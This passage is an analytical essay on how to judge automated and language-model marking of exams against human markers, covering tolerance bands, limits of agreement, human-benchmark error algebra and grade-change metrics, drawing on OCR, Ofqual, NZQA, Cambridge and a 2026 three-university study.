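The exam board OCR has used tolerances to monitor its human markers. Dhawan and Bramley (2013) examined eight papers from OCR's June 2011 GCSE and A level exams in *Estimation of inter-rater reliability*, a study for England's exams regulator, Ofqual. They paired each of four short-question papers, in which every question part was worth less than 8 marks, with a long-question paper that had the same total mark but at least one part worth 8 or more.

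OCR inserted "seed" scripts into each marker's work, for example one in every 20. A senior panel had already agreed a definitive mark for every question on these scripts. If a marker's total deviation on a seed script exceeded the paper's tolerance, the system flagged it. OCR calculated the total deviation by adding the differences between the marker's marks and the definitive marks on each question, ignoring their signs. A marker who gave 2 marks too many on one question and 2 too few on another would have a total deviation of 4, even though the paper total was right.

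The table shows OCR's tolerances beside ten per cent of the scale. It also shows the spread of the differences in total marks (the marker's total minus the definitive total) and the limits of agreement calculated from the means and standard deviations that Dhawan and Bramley report.

| Paper | Marks available | OCR tolerance | Ten per cent of scale | Spread | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
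| A level, long questions | 90 | 10 | 9 | 7.43 | −14.3 to 14.9 |
| A level, short questions | 90 | 5 | 9 | 1.97 | −4.0 to 3.8 |
| A level, long questions | 60 | 4 | 6 | 3.68 | −7.4 to 7.1 |
| A level, short questions | 60 | 3 | 6 | 1.17 | −2.3 to 2.3 |
| GCSE, long questions | 60 | 4 | 6 | 3.51 | −7.7 to 6.1 |
| GCSE, short questions | 60 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| GCSE, long questions | 60 | 4 | 6 | 3.84 | −6.9 to 8.1 |
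| GCSE, short questions | 60 | 3 | 6 | 1.13 | −2.0 to 2.5 |

Dhawan and Bramley compared each marker's average total deviation with the tolerance. On the short-question papers, every marker's average was within the tolerance. On the long-question papers, many averages were outside it. However, on the 90-mark paper, which had a wider tolerance of 10, many were within or close to it.

OCR's tolerances resemble a ten per cent band, but they range from 5% to 11% of the marks available. They also apply to the total deviation, which is usually larger than the difference between two paper totals. If OCR had instead applied a ten per cent band to the limits of agreement for the totals, its human markers would have passed on all four short-question papers and failed on all four long-question papers. The band would also be very loose for some of the short-question papers. On the GCSE paper where human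 markers had a spread of 0.75 marks around the definitive marks, an unbiased machine would pass with a spread of 3 marks, four times as large.

These limits are approximate. Each paper had only 10 to 23 seed scripts, which many people marked, so the differences are not independent. The data also include work by markers whom OCR may have stopped later, and the board's re-marking would have corrected some errors before candidates received results. But the spread on the long-question papers was three to five times that on the matching short-question papers, and these limitations are too small to cast doubt on that contrast.

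The spread did not consistently rise or fall with the definitive mark, which favours a band based on the mark scale over one based on the mark awarded. Dhawan and Bramley nevertheless thought a simple percentage of the paper total inadequate because it ignores the type of question. They suggested setting a tolerance for each question and combining these into one for the script. They argued that too small a tolerance is unfair to markers and too large a tolerance makes monitoring ineffective, and wrote that a rationale for setting the values would be "highly desirable". OCR's practice therefore supports using a band but gives no derivation of ten per cent.

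The assessment company No More Marking applies a more generous formula to automated marking. Its guide, No More Marking's *Double Marker*, updated in May 2026, takes ten per cent of the marks available, adds 1 mark for the subjectivity of English assessment and rounds up:

tolerance = 0.1 × marks available + 1, rounded up to a whole mark

The company's tolerance is 2 marks on an 8-mark question, 3 on a 20-mark question and 4 on a 24-mark question. The company attributes its tolerances to an Ofqual study of marking consistency, which it says found that expert markers differ more on questions worth more marks. That finding supports a tolerance that increases with the marks available, but many formulas would do this, and the guide does not show how either the ten per cent or the additional mark was derived.

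The guide justifies the 3-mark tolerance on a 20-mark question by saying it aligns with the standard deviation of senior examiners. If that means the standard deviation of the differences between their marks, and those differences are normally distributed with no bias, about a quarter of whole-mark differences would be larger than 3. No More Marking also tells users that a mark within tolerance guarantees that the final grade does not depend on the luck of a single marker. A 3-mark tolerance cannot guarantee this, because a 1-mark difference can change the grade of a candidate close to a grade boundary.

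### Short questions and narrow ranges

Ten per cent of a question worth fewer than 10 marks is less than 1 mark, so if both markers award whole marks, the band allows only exact agreement. Adding 1 mark to the band avoids this, but makes it extremely lenient on the smallest questions.

| Marks available | Largest whole-mark difference within ten per cent | No More Marking's tolerance |
|---|---|---|
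| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |

On a 4-mark question, a machine that gave every answer 2 marks would always be within No More Marking's tolerance. On a 2-mark question, any two marks would be within it. The company wrote the formula for English Language assessment, and its smallest example is worth 8 marks, so these results are a reason not to extend the formula to short questions in other subjects.

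Requiring exact agreement is too strict. In the OCR data, exact agreement with the definitive mark averaged between 50% and 100% for question parts worth 6 marks or fewer, and was mostly below 30% for those worth 12 or more. Ten per cent of a 6-mark scale is less than one mark, so the band would class many ordinary human marks on a 6-mark question as errors. The band also changes abruptly with the length of the scale. It allows a difference of 1 mark on a 19-mark question, about 5% of the scale, but 2 marks on a 20-mark question.

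A second difficulty is that candidates' marks rarely cover the whole scale. On one of OCR's short-question GCSE papers, the 3,620 candidates had a mean mark of 30.9 out of 60, with a standard deviation of 6.6. Ten per cent of the scale, 6 marks, is almost one standard deviation. If the marks were roughly normal, a machine that gave every candidate 31 would be within ten per cent of the human mark for about two-thirds of them. Flodén's 70% is not much higher, although the marks on those Master's exams may have varied more. The limits of agreement for such a machine would be about −13 and 13 marks, which would show how far its marks could be from the human ones.

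### From questions to a whole paper

Whether a machine passes also depends on whether the department applies the band to each question or to the whole paper. Suppose an exam has k questions with the same maximum mark, and on each of them the machine has a bias of b and a spread of s. If the differences on separate questions are independent, then for the paper total:

bias = k × b

spread = √k × s

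The spread grows more slowly than the number of questions because some of the random errors cancel. A bias has the same sign every time, so it adds up in full.

Suppose a 100-mark paper has ten 10-mark questions, each with a bias of −0.3 marks and a standard deviation of 1.5 marks. The limits of agreement for a single question are −3.2 and 2.6, far outside a band of 1 mark either way. For the whole paper, the bias is −3, the standard deviation is 4.7 and the limits are −12.3 and 6.3. The lower limit is still outside a band of 10 marks either way, but by much less relative to the band's width. If the differences are normal, about 7 candidates in 100 would get a machine total more than 10 marks below the human total, and about 3 in 1,000 would get one more than 10 marks above it.

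The department could correct the bias by adding 0.3 to every question mark. The limits for the paper would then be −9.3 and 9.3, and the machine would pass. Without the correction, it could still pass on a longer exam, because the bias stays at 3% of the scale however many questions there are, while the spread falls from 15% for one question to 4.7% for ten. Both limits would fit inside ten per cent once the exam had at least 18 such questions, or nine if there were no bias. A supplier could therefore meet the same percentage band by testing its software on longer papers, even if the software marked each answer no more accurately.

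OCR's method of adding up differences without their signs removes this advantage. If the example machine's differences were normally distributed, the average deviation would be about 1.2 marks per question, or 12 marks over the ten questions. A typical script would exceed a tolerance of 10 marks, even though about 93% of the machine totals would be within 10 marks of the human total. Adding up the deviations suits an exam board that wants to detect careless marking, or a teacher who will return marks and feedback on each answer. If the university records only the total, the difference in totals is closer to what matters to the candidate.

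The cancellation also depends on the differences being independent. If a quarter of the variance on each question lay between students, as in the earlier example of clustering, the spread for the ten-question total would be 8.6 marks instead of 4.7, and the limits would be about −19.8 and 13.8. The results on each question would be the same, so only limits calculated from actual paper totals can be compared with a band for the whole paper.

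## The case for judging the machine by how far human markers differ

On OCR's long-question papers, human markers would have failed to meet a ten per cent band. A department that applies such a band to software may be demanding closer agreement than its own staff can achieve. The alternative is to have two people mark the same scripts independently, calculate the limits of agreement between their marks, and accept the machine if its limits against a human are no wider. Cambridge English already uses human marking as the standard in *A guide to hybrid marking of writing*, which assures candidates that an automated score will be as reliable as a certified examiner's.

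Bland and Altman argued in 1986 that if repeated readings by one method vary widely, no other method can agree with it closely. When the established method, here the human examiner, is the more variable one, even a perfect new method will not agree with it.

### The error algebra

Suppose every script has a true mark, defined as the average it would receive from all qualified examiners. Each examiner's mark differs from the true mark by an error with standard deviation h, and the machine's mark by an error with standard deviation a. If these errors are independent and average zero, their variances add:

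spread between two humans = √(h² + h²) = h√2

spread between machine and human = √(a² + h²)

Let h be 5 marks on a 100-mark exam. The differences between two examiners' marks then have a spread of 7.1 marks and limits of agreement of −13.9 and 13.9. A flawless machine, with a = 0, still has limits of −9.8 and 9.8 against either examiner, and all of that disagreement comes from the examiner.

The machine's limits are as wide as the human ones when its error, a, equals the examiner's, h, so this comparison tests whether an unbiased machine is at least as consistent as one examiner. The ten per cent band is a much harder test. Two humans stay within 10 marks of each other about 95% of the time only if h is at most 10/(1.96√2), or about 3.6. If h is 5, the machine's own error can be no more than about 1 mark, a fifth of the examiner's, and if h is above 5.1, no machine can pass.

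Rearranging the formulas gives an estimate of the machine's own error:

a² = (machine–human spread)² − ½ × (human–human spread)²

If two examiners have a spread of 7.1 marks and the machine has a spread of 6 against one of them, a is about 3.3. Under the formula, the machine–human spread can't be less than 0.71 times the human–human spread, apart from sampling error. A smaller ratio suggests that the errors are not independent, perhaps because the examiner saw the machine's marks first.

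The error h includes an examiner's lasting habits as well as momentary lapses, so the benchmark needs two different people, not one person marking twice. With the peak-flow meters, judging by the repeated readings on each, random error alone would have put the limits about 50 l/min either side of the bias. They were actually about 78 l/min either side, because the meters also differed consistently on particular people.

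### Averaging several examiners

IELTS, in *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity*, recommends checking automated markers against a standard set by double or multiple marking. When k examiners mark a script, their errors partly cancel, so their average mark has an error of h/√k. The table shows how far the limits then extend either side of zero when h is 5. The examiner in the first row is not one of those whose marks are averaged.

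| Marker | Own error | Against one examiner | Against the average of three | Against the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another examiner | 5 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Flawless machine | 0 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Good machine | 3 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Erratic machine | 8 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 16.0 |

Averaging several examiners' marks makes it easier to tell a good machine from a mediocre one. A flawless machine's limits of agreement are 71% as wide as another human's when both are compared with one examiner, but 30% as wide when both are compared with the average of ten.

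The machine and the examiners have to be measured against the same kind of reference. If a department compares the machine with the average of three examiners but compares the examiners with each other in pairs, the machine has an advantage. A machine with an error of 6.5 marks would then appear to match examiners with an error of 5.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* gave the machines this advantage, but they still did worse than the humans. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 answers to questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks. Pairs of instructors differed by an average of 0.028 marks, ignoring sign, while the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro with the full rubric, differed from the instructors' consensus by 0.10 marks. Human disagreement was a demanding standard here because the instructors agreed so closely. Their rubric listed the deductions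 for common mistakes, and they gave full marks or zero to about three-quarters of the answers.

Averaging more human marks does not always help much. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 scripts. The correlation averaged 0.64 between individual teachers and 0.84 between averaged pairs. Later studies found smaller gains. In a 2005 study of randomly paired examiners, averaging brought the marks significantly closer to a senior examiner's for at most a quarter of the examiners. The algebra also gives a modest gain here, because averaging the other examiners' marks does not reduce the senior examiner's own error. If that error is also 5 marks, averaging two other examiners narrows the limits only from 13.9 to 12.0.

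### Why examiners disagree

In the algebra, all disagreement between examiners counts as error, but some of it comes from scripts that could fairly receive more than one mark. Morin, Black and colleagues investigated this for Ofqual in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, with seven groups of experienced examiners, four in English language and three in biology. Each group worked on 100 scripts that had been through a review of marking in summer 2016. Every examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed 50 that still carried the original marks and annotations.

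The researchers then selected responses with conflicting marks, discussed them with the examiners and sorted the causes into four categories. A procedural error is a failure to follow the rules, such as misapplying the mark scheme, and an attentional error is a lapse of concentration. Inferential uncertainty means that examiners cannot be sure what the candidate meant. Definitional uncertainty means that the mark scheme does not make clear how many marks the answer should get. A response could fall into several categories.

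| Cause of disagreement | Biology (64 responses) | English language (56 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | 15 | 48 |

One biology candidate wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects", and examiners could reasonably differ over whether to accept it. Another wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", but it is the blood vessels that constrict. Examiners who gave that answer the mark had spotted the keyword without noticing the mistake.

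A benchmark that uses all human disagreement makes allowance for both defensible differences in judgement and careless mistakes. It seems fair to let software choose any mark that a careful examiner could defend, but less fair to let it make as many careless mistakes as people do. A department could ask senior examiners to correct clear errors in the human marks before calculating either set of limits. If such errors made up a third of the human error variance in the earlier example, removing them would reduce h from 5 to 4.1 and the human limits from 13.9 to 11.3. The counts in the table don't show the real proportion, because the researchers deliberately chose responses that were hard to mark.

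Morin and colleagues also found that examiners who could see the original mark tended to leave it unchanged, so marks varied less in reviewing than in fresh marking. If the second examiner sees the first one's marks, the human limits will therefore be too narrow, and a good machine could fail when judged against them.

### An automated speech marker

Cambridge English credits one of its research teams with introducing limits of agreement to language testing. *Assessing L2 English speaking using automated scoring technology* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) compared an automated marker with individual examiners on responses from an online oral English test. It also used Rasch analysis, a statistical method that can separate examiners' severity from candidates' ability. The machine was highly consistent, but its scores were slightly higher than the examiners' average scores after adjustment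 for severity, particularly for weak speakers.

*Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020) compares machine and examiner scores on 9,286 of Cambridge's Linguaskill speaking tests. The root mean square error, which combines bias and spread, was 0.64 points on a scale that runs up to about 6. The limits of agreement could therefore extend no more than about 1.25 points either side of the bias, which is roughly one level of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), the standard scale of language proficiency. The machine also compressed the scale.

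For human markers, the report gives a reliability instead of a spread. Five examiners marked the same 60 candidates, and a single examiner's score for the whole test had a reliability of 0.91. By the earlier formula for the standard error of measurement, this implies a spread of 0.64 points between two examiners only if the candidates' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5. The 60 candidates came from various proficiency levels and may have varied that much. The 9,286 tests probably varied a little less, since their CEFR grades had a standard deviation of about one level, or roughly 1.3 points. The machine therefore either matches the human benchmark or falls slightly short of it, depending on which group's standard deviation is used. Having two examiners mark the same tests as the machine would avoid this ambiguity.

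### New Zealand's automated text scoring

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority has developed its own model, trained on earlier human marks, to mark the essays in a national literacy assessment. In *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) compared the model with human markers on more than 37,000 essays from 2025. Each essay received four scores, for accuracy, content, language and structure, which the reviewers put on a scale from 1 to 4.

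The review measured agreement mainly by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large differences count more than small ones. The model averaged 0.717. Dong and colleagues compared this with about 0.6 for two human markers and concluded that the model agreed with humans better than humans typically agree with each other. They judged its marking good enough for wider use, with human oversight and continued checks.

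The human figure came from a published paper and from a trial of a different writing test with 3,821 double-marked essays, not from the essays in the review. It also appears too low for those in the review. If two humans' marks correlate at ρ, and the machine's score is independent of the individual examiner's error, the machine's correlation with a human can be at most √ρ. When two markers have the same average and spread, QWK equals the correlation, so a human figure of 0.6 would cap the machine's correlation at 0.77. The review reports an average of 0.826, which would require a human correlation of at least 0.68.

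The model's advantage over human markers therefore shrinks from about 0.12 to 0.04 at most, and it could disappear. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over four tasks and four criteria. It also assumes, as Dong and colleagues did, that the model had not learned from these essays. In the model's favour, the human-marked essays were mostly near the pass boundary, and such a narrow range tends to lower QWK.

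The review gives no limits of agreement, but its averages allow an approximation. The model's mean score was 2.58 and the human mean was 2.66, a bias of −0.08 points. With standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.74 and a correlation of 0.826, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.42 points, so the limits are roughly −0.9 and 0.7 on each criterion. The model and human scores differed by more than two points on six essays, which Dong and colleagues traced to missing or truncated text. The Authority would need a second human mark on a sample of the same essays to compare these limits with those between human markers.

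### Low standards, repeated errors and shared bias

The most obvious objection is that a poor machine can pass if human marking is also poor. If h is 8 marks out of 100, two examiners have limits of −22.2 and 22.2, and a machine could be 20 marks out on some scripts and still pass. Agreement between human markers also varies widely. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the paper took its human benchmark from older studies, in which correlations between markers ran from 0.47 to 0.93. The same machine could look acceptable against the lowest of these figures and very poor against the highest.

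A defender of the human benchmark can reply that a machine that matches this inconsistency leaves candidates no worse off than they are now. That is a fair argument for replacing one examiner with software, but not for keeping the current standard. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) argues that close agreement between humans has to come before close agreement with a machine. A department can also keep a tolerance band as a second condition. If its own examiners differ by more than the band allows, it should improve the questions and mark scheme before it tests any software.

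Another objection is that human errors average out over a student's career, while a machine's errors may repeat. Suppose the machine and the examiners are equally accurate on any single paper, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 marks, but a quarter of the machine's error variance comes from a feature of all the student's work, such as a terse style. After ten papers marked by ten different examiners, the error in the student's average has a standard deviation of 1.6 marks. If the machine marks all ten, the standard deviation is 2.9 marks.

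When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times, each model gave almost the same marks every time, so marking again would do little to correct an error. Switching models might not help either. All three models' marks were above the human mark, or all three were below it, on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. This figure is hard to interpret because each assignment had only one human mark. If an examiner gives an essay 8 marks too few, three accurate models will all appear to be 8 marks too generous.

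Human errors do not always average out. Sollerman, in *How Raters Differ*, had six experienced teachers rate the same 74 students in oral mathematics assessments and found frequent systematic differences between them. A severe examiner changes the ranking by lowering marks only for the students in one pile, whereas a machine that is equally harsh on every script does not change it. The machine's repeated errors do harm when they depend on the student. A department can detect such errors by comparing human and automated totals over a whole course, with different examiners marking the papers.

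A machine that learns from human marks may copy the examiners' mistakes. Xu and colleagues wrote that this prevents the Linguaskill automated marker from outperforming the best examiners in its training data. Their claim is too strong for random errors, which a model can average out if it learns from many examiners. A model can also learn one person's habits. *Automated essay scoring in Arabic* (2024) reports that second markers often differed from the original markers by more than the model did. But the model had trained on the original markers' marks, and the second markers tended to be harsher. The model therefore had a chance to learn how severe the original markers were, an advantage the second markers lacked.

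A bias that all examiners share is harder to find, because the true mark in the algebra is the examiners' average, which includes the bias. Suppose examiners have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 marks and also share a bias, perhaps in favour of long answers, that varies from script to script with a standard deviation of 4 marks. The bias cancels when one examiner's mark is subtracted from another's, so the human limits are still −13.9 and 13.9. A machine that copies the bias and has independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 marks has limits of −11.4 and 11.4, comfortably within the human limits. An equally consistent machine without the bias is fairer but only just matches the human benchmark, with limits of −13.9 and 13.9.

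The New Zealand review checked for bias by comparing the model's scores with human marks within gender, ethnic and socioeconomic groups. Dong and colleagues found no evidence of demographic bias and observed that the model seemed to replicate what was already in the human marks. If the examiners had undervalued one group's essays, a model that did the same would have passed this check.

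## The case for judging by changed grades

A fixed band and a human benchmark are both ways to judge the machine by differences in marks, but most candidates receive a grade. Arguably, a difference matters only when it moves someone across a grade boundary. If the boundary is 70, marks of 69 and 70 lead to different grades, even though they are closer together than 64 and 66, which lead to the same grade. Bland and Altman reasoned similarly about the peak-flow meters, asking whether the disagreement would change any decision about a patient.

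### Grade changes within a ten per cent band

A hypothetical 100-mark exam has grade boundaries at 50, 60, 70 and so on. The machine has no bias relative to the human marker, and the differences between their marks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 marks. The limits of agreement are therefore −9.8 and 9.8, so the machine passes if the limits are required to fall within ten per cent of the total marks, or ±10.

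A candidate with a human mark of 65 keeps the same grade if the machine's mark is at least 60 and below 70. The difference must therefore be within 5 marks of zero, or one standard deviation, which happens about 68% of the time. A candidate with 62 has only 2 marks to lose before dropping a grade, but almost 8 to gain before rising one:

P(same grade) = Φ((70 − 62)/5) − Φ((60 − 62)/5) = Φ(1.6) − Φ(−0.4) = 0.60

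Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. This candidate keeps the grade about 60% of the time and drops a grade about 35% of the time. The table gives the percentages for three human marks, and for a group of candidates whose marks are evenly spread across the grades. It also gives percentages for a machine with a bias of −2.

| Human mark | Lower grade, no bias | Same grade, no bias | Higher grade, no bias | Lower grade, bias −2 | Same grade, bias −2 | Higher grade, bias −2 |
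|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 34.5 | 60.1 | 5.5 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 2.3 |
| 65 | 15.9 | 68.3 | 15.9 | 27.4 | 64.5 | 8.1 |
| 68 | 5.5 | 60.1 | 34.5 | 11.5 | 67.3 | 21.2 |
| Evenly spread | 19.5 | 61.0 | 19.5 | 30.4 | 58.3 | 11.4 |

The bias moves the limits to −11.8 and 7.8, so they no longer fit within the ten per cent band. Overall agreement on grades falls only from 61% to 58%, but the share of candidates who get a lower grade from the machine than from the examiner rises from about 20% to 30%. A department that judges by grades should therefore count downward and upward moves separately. On scripts the examiner marked at 68, the harsher machine's grade matches the examiner's more often than before, because it lifts fewer of them into the next grade.

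When the spread is well below the width of a grade, there is no bias and marks are evenly spread, a simple approximation works:

share of grades changed ≈ 0.8 × spread / grade width

If each grade covers ten marks, the differences between automated and human marks would need a spread of about 0.6 marks for 95% of candidates to keep their grade. Marks from two human examiners may differ much more than this. If each examiner has an error of 5 marks, as in the earlier example, their differences would have a spread of 7.1 marks and they would give the same grade only 49% of the time. A standard based on grades therefore still needs a figure for how often human examiners agree.

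### Ofqual's definitive-grade metrics

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has applied this kind of calculation to human markers. In *Marking consistency metrics*, which Ofqual released in November 2018, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira estimated the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one that the definitive marks would produce. They used about 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017, nearly all from the seed scripts and answers that exam boards use to check examiners. The records covered 453 GCSE, AS and A level papers, and 86 qualifications had complete enough data for an overall estimate.

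The calculation has four steps:

1. For each question, find the mean and standard deviation of the differences between examiners' marks and the definitive mark.
2. Add the means and the variances across questions to get the bias and spread for a paper or a whole qualification.
3. For each possible total mark, use a normal curve and the grade boundaries to find the probability of the definitive grade.
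4. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to marks that more candidates received.

The probability for a whole qualification ranged from 0.52 in English language and literature to 0.96 in mathematics. It was always higher than for the separate papers, because some errors cancel when the papers' marks are added and the grade boundaries move further apart. In physics, for example, the spread was typically within 4% of the marks available on a single paper but within 2% for a whole qualification.

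The probability of receiving either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every qualification. Rhead and colleagues cite a 1969 proposal that 95% of candidates should have a true score within one grade of the grade they receive, leaving aside the top and bottom grades. This is a lenient test, since the unbiased machine in the example above changes 39% of grades, but about 99% of its grades are within one grade of the examiner's.

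Rhead and colleagues caution that the exam boards record only one definitive mark for each answer, so an examiner who gives another legitimate mark appears to have made an error. Counting every legitimate mark as correct would raise the probabilities, but nobody has recorded which marks are legitimate. The choice of seeds also affects the result, because a board that chose only easy-to-mark answers would appear more consistent than it was.

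An exam board could run the same calculation on software by having it mark the seeds, although Ofqual's rules do not allow AI as the sole marker (Williamson, 2026, *Principles of AI use in marking*). Step 2 would need to change. Rhead and colleagues added the variances because different examiners usually mark different questions, so their errors are plausibly independent. But one machine marking a whole paper may repeat its errors from question to question. In the earlier ten-question example, treating such errors as independent gave a spread of 3.2 marks instead of 5.7. With ten-mark grades, that would raise the estimated share of unchanged grades from 56% to 75%.

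Ofqual has not set a minimum acceptable value for the metric. Rhead and colleagues thought a single benchmark for every subject would be "a very blunt tool", because some English papers could not reach it and mathematics papers would meet it too easily. They compared papers within each subject instead. A threshold of 0.05 below the subject's average flagged 23% of papers, while a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations below the average flagged 3%.

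Critics have read the results more harshly. Rhead and colleagues modelled the qualification grades from differences on individual questions, but HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a commentary from a higher education think tank, describes the research as a comparison of two grades for each exam. The commentary also calls any grade other than the definitive one "wrong", which assumes that the definitive mark is the only right one.

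Ofqual does not appear to have published newer probabilities for each subject. Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who campaigns for more reliable grades, called the 2018 report the only public source of such measures for qualifications as awarded. In a May 2025 letter to a member of parliament, Ofqual (2025) referred to its published research and gave no new figures. Sherwood reports in *Removing flaws in how exams are marked, graded and appealed* that Ofqual told a parliamentary committee that 96% of GCSE grades and 98% of A level grades were accurate to within one grade, which is again the more lenient test.

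### Degree classes at three universities

A Cambridge-led project called OpRaise applied the grade test to AI in 2026. It released its first results in May as *AI in University Assessment*, and Corsi and colleagues published the full analysis in October. The project used the 761 psychology assignments mentioned earlier, which 125 students had volunteered. The assignments came from Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan (456) and Nottingham (172), covered 50 modules, and included exam essays, coursework and research reports. Staff had marked them between 2022 and 2025 as part of the students' degrees.

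The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. None of the models saw examples of marked work. The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices:

- The prompt contained no mark scheme, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full mark scheme.
- It gave no information about the usual distribution of grades, or gave the percentage in each class, or added to those percentages a warning against bunching marks in the middle.
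- It asked for a mark directly, or asked the model to judge each criterion first, or asked it to choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

Each model marked 153 assignments with every prompt. The researchers kept the prompt that gave each model the smallest root mean square error, then tested it on the other 608 assignments. None of the three chosen prompts contained the full mark scheme. Including it made Gemini less accurate and did not help the other two models. The warning against bunching did not improve any model's accuracy. Gemini's error varied most between prompts, from 8.6 to 11.9 marks.

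UK degree classes are mostly ten marks wide, like the grades in the example. A First is 70 or above, an upper second (2:1) is 60 to 69, a lower second (2:2) is 50 to 59, a Third is 40 to 49, and anything lower is a fail. The table shows how often the machine and human marks fell in the same class. The "combined" rows use an average of the three models' marks, with more weight on the more accurate models. The spreads and limits follow from the bias and root mean square error that Corsi and colleagues report.

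| University | Marker | Same class (%) | Bias | Spread | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Claude | 54.7 | −4.2 | 7.0 | −18 to 10 |
| Cambridge | Gemini | 62.3 | −1.1 | 7.4 | −16 to 13 |
| Cambridge | GPT | 58.5 | −2.6 | 6.8 | −16 to 11 |
| Cambridge | Combined | 63.2 | −2.5 | 6.9 | −16 to 11 |
| Manchester Met | Claude | 36.8 | −3.4 | 10.0 | −23 to 16 |
| Manchester Met | Gemini | 34.3 | −1.8 | 10.8 | −23 to 19 |
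| Manchester Met | GPT | 35.4 | −2.8 | 10.5 | −23 to 18 |
| Manchester Met | Combined | 34.9 | −2.7 | 10.1 | −23 to 17 |
| Nottingham | Claude | 47.8 | −3.7 | 6.6 | −17 to 9 |
| Nottingham | Gemini | 56.5 | −0.8 | 6.7 | −14 to 12 |
| Nottingham | GPT | 47.8 | −2.9 | 7.0 | −17 to 11 |
| Nottingham | Combined | 52.9 | −2.3 | 6.3 | −15 to 10 |

OpRaise gave the range of class agreement as 35% to 65%, while a summary by ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the work, gave 35% to 63%. OpRaise described this as too low for any use of AI marking, but did not say what percentage would be enough. All the machines would also fail a ten per cent band. The study gives no comparable percentage for human markers.

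The models did worst on the weakest and strongest work. On average, their combined marks were 11.6 too high for assignments with human marks below 50, and 11.9 too low for Firsts. With errors of that size, an essay given 75 would receive about 63 and become a 2:1, while one given 45 would receive about 57 and become a 2:2. For assignments given 60 to 64, the combined marks were only 1.7 too low on average. Sorting the work by a single human mark exaggerates this pattern, as explained earlier, but the models' marks also varied much less than the examiners'.

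The October analysis does not support a suggestion in the University of Cambridge's May news release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, that agreement was highest at Cambridge because its students had the narrowest range of marks. Nottingham's marks had the narrowest range, with a standard deviation of 7.0 compared with 9.0 at Cambridge. The combined marks were off by an average of 8.3 at Manchester Met and 5.2 at Cambridge, ignoring sign, and Corsi and colleagues attributed only about an eighth of that gap to the different mix of grades. Even among assignments given marks in the 60s, the average error at Manchester Met was more than twice that at Cambridge.

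### Where the boundaries fall

The main objection to judging by grades is that the result depends on the grade boundaries and the candidates as well as on the marker. If a machine is unbiased and its differences from the examiner have a standard deviation of 5 marks, it leaves about 37% of grades unchanged when each grade is 5 marks wide, 61% when it is 10 and 80% when it is 20. With ten-mark grades, it would leave 68% unchanged if the examiner had given every candidate 65, but only 48% if the examiner had given every candidate 60.

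The combined marks had the same average error at Cambridge and Nottingham, 5.2 marks ignoring sign, and their limits were slightly narrower at Nottingham. Yet they matched the human class for 63% of assignments at Cambridge and 53% at Nottingham. The class boundary at 60 is a likely reason. Human marks averaged 67.7 at Cambridge and 62.9 at Nottingham. The machines marked lower on average, so the average combined mark was about 65 at Cambridge, in the middle of the 2:1 class, but close to 60 at Nottingham. Gemini and Claude had almost the same spread at Nottingham, but Gemini had much less bias and agreed with the human class more often.

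Software that gives every script the same mark can do well on class agreement, as it can with a ten per cent band. At Cambridge, 53% of the test assignments had human marks in the 60s, so software that gave every essay 65 would have matched the human class for 53% of them. At Manchester Met it would have matched about 36%, slightly more than the combined marks did. Yet the combined marks there had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human marks, so they did contain some information about quality that class agreement alone would not reveal.

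Grade agreement also does not measure the size of the errors. All three universities restrict marks in the 2:1 class to 62, 65 and 68. If a machine gives 68 where the examiner gave 62, the class is the same, although the mark is 6 out. Such differences can still affect a student's degree result if the university bases it on an average of marks from many modules. Very small differences can also change a class. In the repeat marking described earlier, the standard deviation of GPT's marks for an assignment averaged only 0.73, but 13% of the assignments changed class at least once.

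The staff and students OpRaise consulted considered agreement on degree class more meaningful than a correlation, but acknowledged that it could hide differences within a class. Defenders of the grade test can reply that a department can publish the bias and limits of agreement for the marks alongside a table of human grades against machine grades, which shows how many candidates move up or down and by how many grades.

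The limits are also useful when the boundaries change. If the differences are roughly normal and the bias and spread are similar across the mark range, a department can estimate the effect of new boundaries from the bias, the spread and the distribution of candidates' marks. It cannot work out the bias and spread from the percentage of unchanged grades. Moving the boundaries can also offset a constant bias. If the machine marks every script 2 marks too low and the exam board lowers every boundary by 2 marks, no candidate loses a grade because of the bias. A university that keeps the boundary for a First at 70 would have to correct the marks instead.

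## The case that agreement with human marks is not enough

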